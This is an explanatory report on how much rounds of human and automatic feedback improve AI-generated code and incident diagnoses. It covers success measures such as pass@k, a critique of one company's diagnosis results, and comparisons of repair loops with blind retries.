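# Human correction of AI-generated code, configurations and diagnoses: how many rounds help and where they stall

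## What a correction round is and how its success is counted

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now write programs, draft the configuration files that set up servers and networks, and diagnose why a computer system has broken down. Each of these products is an artefact, meaning something that someone is going to use. Many artefacts are faulty at first. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol in October 2026 on 90 long programming tasks, chosen because weaker models had failed them. GPT-6-Sol completed 65.6% of the tasks from scratch. The usual remedy for a faulty artefact is for a person or a program to point out the fault and for the model to try again, repeating the cycle if the new version is still wrong. It is harder to establish how much each repetition helps, because the most obvious way of counting successes overstates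 the benefit of feedback.

### The loop, with a small example

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes this:

```
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle item. The request comes with two tests. The function passes the first by returning 2 for the list 3, 1, 2. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, which fails the second test because the answer should be 2.5, halfway between the two middle numbers. A checker is whatever decides whether an artefact has failed. Here the checker is the tests, but it can also be a compiler, a trial deployment or a person reading the result.

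The test run then prints that it expected 2.5 and got 3, and a script pastes this feedback into a new request along with the faulty function. The model revises the function to average the two middle items when a list has even length. Then both tests run again, including the one that passed before, because a revision can break something that worked (a regression). This time both pass and the loop ends. One correction round consists of feedback, revision and a fresh check. The first attempt is not a round, since nothing has been corrected yet.

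*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same loop, but adds a written explanation of what went wrong after the error message and before the repair. Raw error messages tend to give a model little information.

Studies differ in what the model receives on its next try. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, sent back the task, the latest program and its error message. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, kept the whole conversation when correcting cloud configuration files. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, reset the code to its original state each time and passed along the failed patch with the test output. All of these are correction rounds, but a second round in one study may not be equivalent to a second round in another.

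### Where feedback comes from, and what is left for a person

The line "expected 2.5, got 3" is tool output. The model that wrote the code, or a different one, could also comment on the failure. It might correctly write that the function mishandles lists of even length, or it might write just as confidently that the function forgets to sort, which is wrong. A person could also write "average the two middle values when the count is even". Tool output and model comments count as automatic feedback because they need no human attention. Human feedback is a comment that a person wrote about this particular failure.

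Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, sorted feedback by whether it shows where the fault lies and how to fix it. Compiler messages locate only syntax and type errors. Test results locate only the faults that the tests cover, and they don't show how to fix them. A written comment can do both, though a novice's may do neither well. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's "novice" and "expert" comments. It was given the correct solution when playing the expert, so it had more information than most real reviewers have. This simulated human feedback cost about 1.5% of what human annotators would have charged.

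A person in the loop may have two different jobs, noticing that an artefact has failed and explaining what is wrong with it. In the median example, tests detect the failure. Without tests, whoever reads the code has to notice it, and current models do this poorly. Li and colleagues gave five recent models, including GPT-6-Sol, work that an earlier agent had submitted as finished, without telling them that it still failed hidden tests. On the programming tasks, the models' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the unsuccessful runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the same models passed most of those tests when working from scratch. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash looked over the inherited code, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. Noticing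 the defect was not always enough, since in 11 of 30 sampled failures GPT-6-Sol named it, tried to repair it and still failed.

Correction rounds matter for the oversight of AI beyond programming exercises, because reading a model's output, saying what is wrong and asking again is probably the most common way people keep AI output usable. This takes time, but researchers seldom have good figures for how much. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 participants to spend about an hour each and collected 80 comments on faulty GPT-4 programs. That is roughly 12 minutes per comment, but they did not record how long the debugging actually took. Time spent on a comment is wasted if the model would have fixed the program on a second try without it.

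### Counting success on 100 tasks

In an invented example, a model attempts 100 programming tasks, each with tests, and solves 40 on the first attempt. The other 60 go into correction, and each task leaves as soon as its program passes. Round 1 solves 18 more, round 2 solves 8 and round 3 solves 4. The 30 tasks still unsolved when correction stops are the residual failures.

Cumulative success is the share of all tasks solved by the end of a given round. It rises from 40% before round 1 to 58% after round 1, 66% after round 2 and 70% after round 3. The per-round success rate is the share of tasks still failing at the start of a round that are solved in that round. Round 1 solves 18 of 60 (30%), round 2 solves 8 of 42 (19%), and round 3 solves 4 of 34 (12%). The cumulative figure measures what the whole process delivers, while the per-round rate is more useful for deciding whether to run another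 round.

Then there is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, with no feedback between them. Drawing k programs and seeing whether any of them passes gives noisy results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew a larger number n for each task (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and worked out how often a random handful of k would contain at least one:

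pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose the model writes four independent programs for each task in the invented set. All four are correct on 12 tasks, three on 20, two on 12, one on 28, and none on the last 28. That makes 160 correct programs out of 400, so pass@1 is 40%, the same as for the first attempts above. For pass@2, each task counts as the fraction of its six possible pairs that include a correct program. That fraction is 1/2 for tasks with one correct program, 5/6 for those with two, and 1 for those with three or four. The total is 28 × 1/2 + 12 × 5/6 + 32 = 56, so pass@2 is 56%. The same arithmetic gives 65% for three attempts and 72% for four.

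| Attempts per task | Failing beforehand | Solved with feedback | Per-round success rate | Cumulative success | pass@k, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first attempt) | 100 | 40 | – | 40% | 40% |
| 2 (round 1) | 60 | 18 | 30% | 58% | 56% |
| 3 (round 2) | 42 | 8 | 19% | 66% | 65% |
| 4 (round 3) | 34 | 4 | 12% | 70% | 72% |

Arimbur ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. First attempts solved 120, and four correction rounds solved another 16, 6, 5 and 1. As shares of the problems still unsolved before each round, these are success rates of 36%, 21%, 23% and 6%. The third round added fewer solutions than the second, but its success rate was no worse. The two-point difference between their rates is not meaningful, since only 22 problems remained before the third round.

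The published names for these measures are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues call cumulative success passItr@n, and Liufu and colleagues call it Resolved@K. Both count the first attempt as number one, so Resolved@2 covers a single correction round. Arimbur numbers the first attempt zero and calls the measure "cumulative pass@1", which is different from pass@k despite the similar name. After one retry, the measure Liufu and colleagues call conditional recovery is the same as the per-round success rate of round 1.

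### Why a rising curve proves little

Cumulative success cannot fall when solved tasks leave the loop, because each round only adds the tasks it solves, if any, to the previous total. If a revision makes a failing program worse, the total does not change. The total could drop only if the model kept revising programs that already pass.

The curve also rises for a model that receives no information. If a task has a 10% chance of success on any one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 19% after two attempts and 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n. More generally, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the share of tasks solved at least once never falls as attempts accumulate, and that it keeps rising as long as some tasks are neither impossible nor certain to be solved. They stress that these extra solutions are usable only with a sound checker, because without one nobody knows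 which attempt to keep.

The fair comparison is therefore the same number of further attempts without feedback. In the invented set, round 1 solved 18 tasks and a blind second attempt would have solved 16, so the feedback added two. After three rounds, the success rate with feedback has risen 30 points to 70%, but four blind attempts would have reached 72%, so by then the feedback has done slight harm.

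In two studies of small models, retrying with only the original request worked at least as well as retrying with the failed program and its test results. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, retried failed programs from Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size). Success rose from 56.6% to 68.8% with up to eight retries in which the model saw the failed program and its test output, and to 74.9% with up to eight retries in which it saw only the original request. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, collected 290 cases in which models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had already failed eight times, and gave each case four more tries. The models solved 26 cases when they saw the failed program and the facts from the test run, and the same number when they saw neither.

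These models are very small, so their doing worse with feedback than with blind retries is weak evidence about GPT-6. Stronger models seem to benefit more from feedback. Arimbur compared up to five attempts with error messages against five independent attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, did better with independent attempts (79.9% against 76.8%), while the larger Llama 3.3 70B did better with feedback (93.3% against 90.9%). The two conditions also differed in sampling randomness, so feedback may not account for all of the difference.

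Training also affects whether feedback helps. Liufu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model, on 500 software issues from real projects. When the first attempt failed, a retry with the failed patch and test output succeeded 11.6% of the time, compared with 13.7% for a blind retry. After they trained the model to recover from its own failures, retries succeeded 19.0% of the time with feedback and 17.0% without.

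In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models (ones anybody can download) over ten attempts. On competitive programming problems, models that tried again with only their earlier attempts in view gained 17.8 percentage points on average. With comments from the best available teacher model, they gained 35.1. About half of the improvement was therefore possible without a teacher, and a study that reported only the 35.1 would have credited the comments with all of it. A person's comment is worth the time it takes to write only if it also helps more than the error message, which a script can return with almost no effort.

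## Reading a correction curve: a worked example from incident diagnosis

Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping company, uses an AI system called Bian Que to help run its online shop's search engine and to diagnose the cause when something goes wrong. The engine consists of dozens of service modules, and the roughly 100 engineers who maintain it release tens of changes on an average day. The Kuaishou team published its results in 2026, after more than six months of continuous use. Their results include a correction curve that reaches 99.0% after engineers comment on the system's failures, and the counts behind it are small enough to check by hand.

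### What a Skill is and how a comment changes it

A large search engine produces far more metrics, logs and change records than a model can usefully read. If the model receives all of them at once, it misses the relevant signal and starts inventing explanations. Bian Que therefore uses Skills, which are structured documents that each cover a particular kind of event. One part of a Skill lists the data and stored knowledge to fetch, and another holds the prompt that tells the model how to reason from them to a diagnosis. A language model writes the Skills, starting from descriptions of the available data. By default this is Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

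Suppose searches slow down shortly after a release. The Skill fetches response times and the list of recent releases, and the resulting diagnosis is that the newest release caused the slowdown. An engineer replies, "The release is unrelated. Check the cache hit rate, which fell ten minutes earlier." The model then works out that the Skill's data list left out the cache metric, and adds it. If the metric had been there and the prompt had led to the wrong conclusion, the model would rewrite the prompt. If a piece of stored knowledge was wrong or out of date, the system would replace that entry and leave the Skill unchanged. None of these fixes requires anyone to edit code.

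### From 82 events to 103

The team sampled 104 events from production logs. Of these, 44 were alerts and 60 were inspections, in which Bian Que looks for risks that have not yet set off an alert. Senior engineers recorded the correct diagnosis for each event, and a Skill counted as correct if it led to that diagnosis. Bian Que first had up to five independent attempts at writing a Skill for each event. Senior engineers then commented, in up to five correction rounds, on the six events that all five attempts had missed.

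| Step | Failing beforehand | Alerts solved | Inspections solved | Success rate of the step | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 104 | 31 | 51 | 79% | 82 (78.8%) |
| Attempt 2 | 22 | 5 | 1 | 27% | 88 (84.6%) |
| Attempt 3 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 38% | 94 (90.4%) |
| Attempt 4 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 30% | 97 (93.3%) |
| Attempt 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 14% | 98 (94.2%) |
| Round 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 101 (97.1%) |
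| Round 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 102 (98.1%) |
| Round 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 103 (99.0%) |
| Round 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 103 (99.0%) |
| Round 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 103 (99.0%) |

The team calls both halves of this table pass@k, although the second half shows cumulative success, so one of the team's main claims is easy to misread. The team says a single round of feedback raises "pass@1" from 94.2% to 97.1%, but 94.2% is the share solved within five attempts. The first attempt solved 78.8%. Bian Que solved 21 more events after its first attempt, 16 through blind retries and five after comments.

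The published text also describes inspections as levelling off from the third round, but the counts show 59 of 60 solved from the second round onward. The one success in round three was an alert. The curve plateaus at the end because a single inspection event failed five times in a row.

The team attributes the remaining failures to "higher problem complexity" that more domain knowledge cannot resolve. That may be true of this event, but chance could produce much the same result. If every round had a 50% chance of fixing each event that was still failing, at least one of the six would still be failing after five rounds about 17% of the time.

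### How little six events can show

After comments, Bian Que reached the right diagnosis on five of the six events, or 83%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 99.6%. A true rate of 36% would produce five or more successes out of six only 2.5% of the time, and a true rate of 99.6% would produce five or fewer just as rarely. For the first round alone, with three successes out of six, the interval is 12% to 88%.

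The textbook formula for error bars, which assumes that estimates scatter in a bell curve, gives 54% to 113% for the same five out of six. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula for fewer than a few hundred cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it is erratic for high or low rates in small samples, and describes the exact interval as reliable but somewhat wide. For yes-or-no outcomes, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which here gives 44% to 97%. With six events, the choice between the exact and Wilson intervals hardly matters, because both are consistent with a method that fails more often than it works and with one that almost always works.

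The 99.0% looks much firmer because it is a share of 104 events, but 98 of those never received a comment.

It also depends on having the reference diagnoses. When one of five attempts is right, an on-call engineer benefits only if someone can tell which one. In production, where there are no reference diagnoses, engineers confirmed 80% of Bian Que's diagnoses as correct, which is close to the first-attempt figure of 78.8% and far below 99.0%.

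### What would have happened without the comments

None of the six events got further attempts without comments, so we can't tell how many of the five successes were due to the comments. The fifth blind attempt had solved one of the seven events still unsolved. At that rate, five more blind attempts would have solved about three of the six. The true number would probably be lower, because events still unsolved after five attempts tend to be hard.

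Switching models might also have worked. The team tested several models on 36 of the events, again without comments. Qwen3.5-35B solved 26 at the first attempt and 34 within five attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 28 at the first attempt and all 36 within five. So another model solved at least some of the events that the default model had failed to solve, without an engineer's help.

Senior engineers supplied both the reference diagnoses and the corrections, so some comments may have contained the answer. A success after such a comment shows that the model can carry out an instruction, but it is weaker evidence that a hint would have been enough. During a real incident, a hint is often all an engineer can offer.

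*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) included a control with extra attempts. The model in this study revised Skills from records of its own runs, without human comments. With GPT-5.5 on SearchQA, a set of search questions, repeated attempts with the original Skill came within 0.43 percentage points of a single attempt with the revised one. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, they scored 31 points lower. The scoring favoured repeated attempts, because a task counted as solved if any attempt was right. Extra attempts can evidently match nearly all of a gain or very little of it, depending on the task.

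### Fixed Skills, missing knowledge and 13 days without feedback

The team also tested two reduced versions of Bian Que on the 104 events, with five attempts per event and no comments. The first used fixed, hand-written Skills. It solved 68 events at the first attempt and 87 within five, compared with 82 and 98 for the full system. (The published first-attempt total is 67, but the counts for alerts and inspections add up to 68.) The second version wrote its own Skills but had no access to stored knowledge from earlier cases. It solved 74 events at the first attempt and 90 within five.

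Five attempts are too few to establish the team's conclusion that fixed Skills have "irreducible blind spots", because the fourth attempt still added six events and the fifth added two. Its conclusion about stored knowledge is better supported. Retries added 16 events both with the knowledge and without it, and the version without it stayed eight or nine events behind throughout, so retrying did not make up for the missing knowledge.

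The best evidence for feedback comes from a 13-day comparison on live traffic, in which the team ran Bian Que with and without its feedback pathway. Without feedback, accuracy on alerts fell from about 75% to about 32%. With feedback, it stayed above 80%, apart from occasional dips when new kinds of failure appeared. The team attributes the fall to new alerts that the frozen Skills and knowledge did not cover. This is plausible for an engine that changes dozens of times a day, and accuracy would presumably fall more slowly on a more stable system.

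Unlike the test on six events, this comparison has a control. But switching off the pathway removed several things at once, including changes to Skills and stored knowledge, and the lessons the system drew automatically from its own errors. The result is good evidence that Bian Que needed constant updating, but it doesn't show how much of that updating had to come from people or how much a single comment helped.

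The headline results from six months of use are even weaker evidence. Alerts fell by 75% and the average time to resolve an incident fell by more than half, but these figures compare the months after launch with the single month before it. The team also attributes most of the drop in alerts to catching bad releases and hidden risks early, which has little to do with correcting diagnoses.

### Correcting one case and improving the next

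Bian Que is designed to use an engineer's comment both to fix the current diagnosis and to change how it handles later events. For later events, it keeps the revised Skill, immediately adds the corrected case to a short-term memory, and extracts general lessons for a knowledge base that a daily process cleans up. The curve for the six events covers only fixes to the current diagnosis, because each round retried the same events, while the 13-day comparison covers the effect on later events.

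Even a repair to the same case may not last. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), agents built on Qwen3.6-27B got another chance at 185 tasks they had previously failed. Plain retrying solved 42 of them, but only 22 of those (52.4%) were solved again when the task returned. In the other condition, the agent wrote a lesson from its own failure and stored it in a small add-on to the model's weights. That solved 52 tasks, of which 40 (76.9%) were solved again. Nearly half of the plain-retry fixes were therefore luck, or at least not repeatable. A curve that records each case as solved the first time it passes does not show these later failures.

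A lasting lesson may still help only with the case it came from. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem had Claude Sonnet 5 work through 97 customer-service tasks for a bank four times. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and stored a rule based on it. It solved 26 tasks on the first pass and 48 on the fourth, while the version without memory solved 22 on the first pass and about the same number on later ones. By late in the first pass, the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the results were barely better than without it. *Learning on the Job* attributes this to the tasks having little in common. Incidents in a single search engine probably overlap more, but whether a correction helps more than once depends on how much they overlap.

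A correction can also do damage. Developers told Yan, Lian and colleagues (*SkillLens*, 2026) that changing a Skill to fix one case may break others that used to work, so they have to recheck the old cases. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) documents 307 cases in which a Skill made an agent fail or become much less efficient. In most of the outright failures, the Skill was not obviously irrelevant. The Bian Que total of 103 would not reflect such damage, because the correction rounds covered only events that were still failing.

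Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that broadly worded lessons did the most harm, because agents applied them to situations that only looked similar. In the invented example above, "check the cache hit rate when searches slow down after an index rebuild" is a safer lesson than "slow searches are a cache problem". Their system tests each lesson and keeps it only if it helps on similar cases, does no harm on look-alikes where it shouldn't apply, and doesn't break previously solved cases. If a lesson helps in some places and hurts in others, the system narrows the conditions for using it and tests it once more. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, also check every update to their diagnosis system for overfitting and regressions before applying it.

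Such checks reject many proposed revisions. In the study by Liu and colleagues, only 55 of 388 Skill revisions set a new best score on the cases reserved for checking. A revision that passes can still lower the score on the final test. The one selected for GPT-5.5 on a set of mathematics problems gained 5.7 points on the reserved cases but lost 6.6 on the final test.

### Questions for any correction curve

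- How many cases were still failing when each round began, and how many make up the flat part at the end?
- What would the same number of further attempts have solved without comments, or with a different model?
- Who or what decides that a case is solved, and will that checker be available in everyday use?
- Did the person commenting already know the answer?
- After each change, did anyone rerun the cases that had passed before?
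- Did the fix hold when the same case came back, and did it help with any other case?

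## Automatic repair of generated code: how many rounds pay before a person is asked

Unlike incident diagnoses, programs can be checked by a computer, so tests and compilers can guide the first correction rounds cheaply and without anyone watching. Arimbur ran two Gemini models on more than 800 programming problems between them, with up to four correction rounds each, for less than $20 in total. In the study by Olausson and colleagues, a single human comment took roughly 12 minutes. Someone has to write the tests, but every round can reuse them.

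The automatic rounds are therefore the baseline for judging human comments. For models from 2024 and 2025, most of the improvement from automatic repair came in the first two rounds, or the first three or four with some tools. Coding agents of late 2026 run such rounds before a person sees any code, so people see different kinds of failures.

### Seven models over four rounds

Arimbur tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted the 164 HumanEval problems and 257 problems from MBPP, another set of short Python exercises.

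All seven models improved on both sets. Over four rounds, the gain on HumanEval ranged from 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3 32B to 17.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MBPP it ranged from 16.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 30.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding up the HumanEval counts for all seven models gives these per-round success rates:

| Round | Failing beforehand | Solved in the round | Per-round success rate |
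|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

The first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the gain from four rounds, depending on the model and the problem set. Arimbur calls this a share of the "achievable" gain, but 110 of the 229 failures remained after the fourth round, and further rounds might have solved a few more. The third round did almost as well as the second, so there is no special reason to stop after exactly two when a round costs only a fraction of a cent.

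Some of the first-round gain came from correcting the answer's format. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first attempts scored only 73.2% on HumanEval, partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the script that extracted the program. In a small trial on 50 competitive programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0% to 16%, and Arimbur attributes the zero partly to strict rules on how programs must read input and print output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, lists format correction among the effects that make feedback look more valuable than it is. A clearer request or a better extraction script would prevent many of these failures.

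The wording of the repair request seems to matter too. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to work out what the error meant and what had caused it before rewriting the function, the model gained 12.2 points over two rounds, compared with 6.7 for a plain request. But with the plain request, the same model reached 90.9% after two rounds in the main experiment and only 87.8% in this one, so a few points of the difference may be noise.

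### Ten rounds with different tools

Most repair tools stop after a fixed number of rounds, often three or five, and nobody has justified these limits with data. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed ten rounds. They tested four published repair tools, one of them in two versions, and a plain chat loop, each with three inexpensive models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and the older GPT-4o mini. The table shows the percentage increase in completed tasks from each round to the next, averaged over the three models.

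| Tool and task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Best later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code, tests in the request | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
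| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code, no tests in the request | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four rounds bring most of the gain. The right limit varies, though. OpenCodeInterpreter with tests in the request gained almost nothing after the first round, while the plain chat loop still gained 12.7% in the fourth. For a given tool, the three models' curves had similar shapes even when they started at very different levels.

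The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows differ in whether the model saw the tests before writing its first program. When it had not seen them, the first round raised completions almost tenfold. That round evidently served mostly to give the model information it had from the start in the other version. A very large first-round gain can therefore be a sign that the request was incomplete and should have included the tests.

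Kiecker and colleagues didn't compare repair with blind retries, so their table can't show how much of each gain was due to feedback. There is good evidence, though, that gains flatten over successive rounds. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, found that gains leveled off after two or three rounds for five models of the GPT-4o generation, and Adnan and Kuhn, in *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*, describe the decline in effectiveness as exponential.

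### Crashes, wrong answers and slow programs

On HumanEval, the models in Arimbur's study eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the program uses a variable or function it never defined. The error message gives the missing name. The models repaired about 66% of syntax errors, where the text isn't valid Python, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but returns a wrong result. Assertion errors were the most common failures for every model. On the shorter MBPP problems, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

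Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, used harder problems, the 32 from the programming site LeetCode that four models had failed most often. The models got up to ten attempts in Python and in Java, and had access to all their earlier programs and error messages. Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more tests than the last, even if it still failed some, so their rates aren't comparable with Arimbur's.

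By this measure, the models fixed 15 of 17 compile errors, but only 34% of 1,184 wrong answers and 20% of 230 programs that ran too slowly. The published summary also describes runtime errors (crashes) as easy to fix, which holds for Python (24 of 29 fixed) but not for Java (4 of 17).

Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Together they fixed 56% of their wrong answers, twice the 27% that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini fixed. They also kept solving problems over many rounds, while the other two often stalled after one or two. The reasoning models were only slightly better at fixing slow programs (23% against 18%). A slow program usually needs a different algorithm, and the feedback was only an instruction to reduce the running time. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 submitted ten programs in a row that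 each passed more than 99% of the tests and then exceeded the time limit.

So it makes sense to try another automatic round after a crash, but to ask a person to suggest another method if the program is still too slow after two rounds.

### Tasks the model can already solve

The task may be a better predictor of recovery than the error. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through up to ten repair attempts on tasks from HumanEval, an extended MBPP, and the introductory and competition levels of the APPS benchmark. Each task began with several independent programs. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover when at least one of the others had passed as when they had all failed.

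Repair is less impressive when another first attempt at the same task has already passed, because a retry without error messages would also have a fair chance, and the loop is often recovering something the model could have produced anyway. When every independent attempt has failed, giving the model error messages rarely leads to a passing solution. Making a few independent attempts at the start therefore takes little compute and helps show whether repair rounds are worth running.

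The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. By then, the programs that eventually recovered were already passing 46 percentage points more of their tests than the others. About 38% of the programs that failed to recover came back as the same wrong program for ten attempts, rising to about 49% when the model received its full history of attempts. The full history didn't improve recovery overall, and it lowered the recovery rate on the competition problems by 7.5 points. A script can compare each new program with the last and end the loop as soon as one comes back unchanged.

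### Repair against independent attempts at equal cost

Arimbur compared repair with five independent attempts on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 32B. Llama 4 Scout did better with repair (89.6% against 86.0%), and Qwen3 32B reached 92.7% either way. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better without feedback. Repair also used fewer tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair used 112,000 tokens and independent attempts used 231,000.

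However, the token comparison is biased against independent attempts, because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the independent condition drew all five programs for every problem, including the many that the model solved on its first try. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 236 programs in the repair condition and 820 in the independent condition. With the same number of tokens per program, independent attempts that stopped at the first success would have used roughly 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair used.

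Verma let both methods stop at the first success, and there blind retries were cheaper at every size. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 MBPP problems, with up to eight retries:

| Model size | Solved with test output | Solved with blind retries | Output tokens with test output | Output tokens with blind retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68.8% | 74.9% | 129,000 | 63,000 |
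| 3 billion | 73.5% | 77.8% | 84,000 | 76,000 |
| 7 billion | 81.0% | 82.0% | 55,000 | 49,000 |

The disadvantage of repair shrinks as the models get better, and at 7 billion parameters it is within the noise. Verma also ran a placebo, in which the model received its failed program and only a notice that it was wrong. Any advantage of real test output over the placebo was too small to distinguish from chance. With the larger models in Dai and colleagues' study, test output did somewhat better, repairing 57.9% of programs in one round compared with 53.1% for a bare notice. Output from a static checker, which looks for errors and style problems without running the program, repaired 49.2%, perhaps because style complaints distract the model from the real fault.

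Repair isn't always the better choice with larger models either. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared up to eight independent programs with a chain of up to eight revisions on 167 competitive programming problems. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the independent programs did better, even when the chain included error messages, and their lead was largest on hard problems. The lead remained when Gu and colleagues picked the best program from each chain, as they had from the independent programs, instead of taking the last one. The programs within a chain were more alike, and the model reasoned less before writing each one.

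I expect feedback quality to explain much of the disagreement between Gu and colleagues and Arimbur. Arimbur's models received errors from the same tests that decided success. Gu and colleagues' models received errors only from the example tests published with each problem, so a program could fail the hidden tests without the model getting any error message. Gu and colleagues also used much harder problems.

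Training can make repair more worthwhile. *MURPHY* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model during training for failed programs whose error messages lead to a later fix. The small model Qwen3-4B gained most on medium and hard problems, a little over four points after five attempts.

None of these comparisons includes a leading model from late 2026. On this evidence, a reasonable default for a capable model with good tests is one or two repair rounds, then a new attempt from the original request, before asking a person for feedback.

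### When the tests are wrong or missing

Most of these experiments came with reliable tests, but a bug report in a real project usually doesn't, so the agent has to write its own. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hurts repair. One agent wrote a test from the bug report without seeing any proposed fix. A second agent then revised its fix up to five times until the test passed, and hidden official tests checked whether the bug was gone. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, and from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

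| Model and benchmark | No test feedback | Tests by the same model | Official tests as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

Correction rounds made the Qwen model worse when it worked from its own tests. A good test fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct fix. Only 22% of the Qwen model's tests did this, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's. With GPT-5.6's tests, the Qwen model reached 65.3%. On SWE-bench Pro, even GPT-5.6 gained almost nothing from its own tests, possibly because each task there involves more separate behaviours than one test covers.

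The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because the official tests both supply the feedback and decide the score, and there was no control with blind retries. Still, the 11-point gap on SWE-bench Pro between GPT-5.6's own tests and the official ones suggests that a person's time would be best spent providing correct tests. A person only has to provide a test once, and the agent can then use it in every round.

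Without tests, a repair loop can do more harm than good. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in 800 short C++ programs, some of them already correct. The models received no test results and no record of earlier rounds. In runs that began with a correct program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fixing one supposed bug at a time, broke the code in 29% of rounds that started with working code and repaired it in only 6% of rounds that started with broken code. Rewriting the whole file instead lowered the breakage rate to about 17%. In some runs, the model ended up adding and removing the same change indefinitely. Stronger models should break less code, but they too need some evidence that a program is finished.

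### What late-2026 agents leave for a person

A coding agent edits files, runs tests and reads the results on its own, so it may go through several rounds of correction before its first submission. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) reports that the model MiMo-V2.5 edited and tested again after 77% of failed tests, and after 86% once it had further training.

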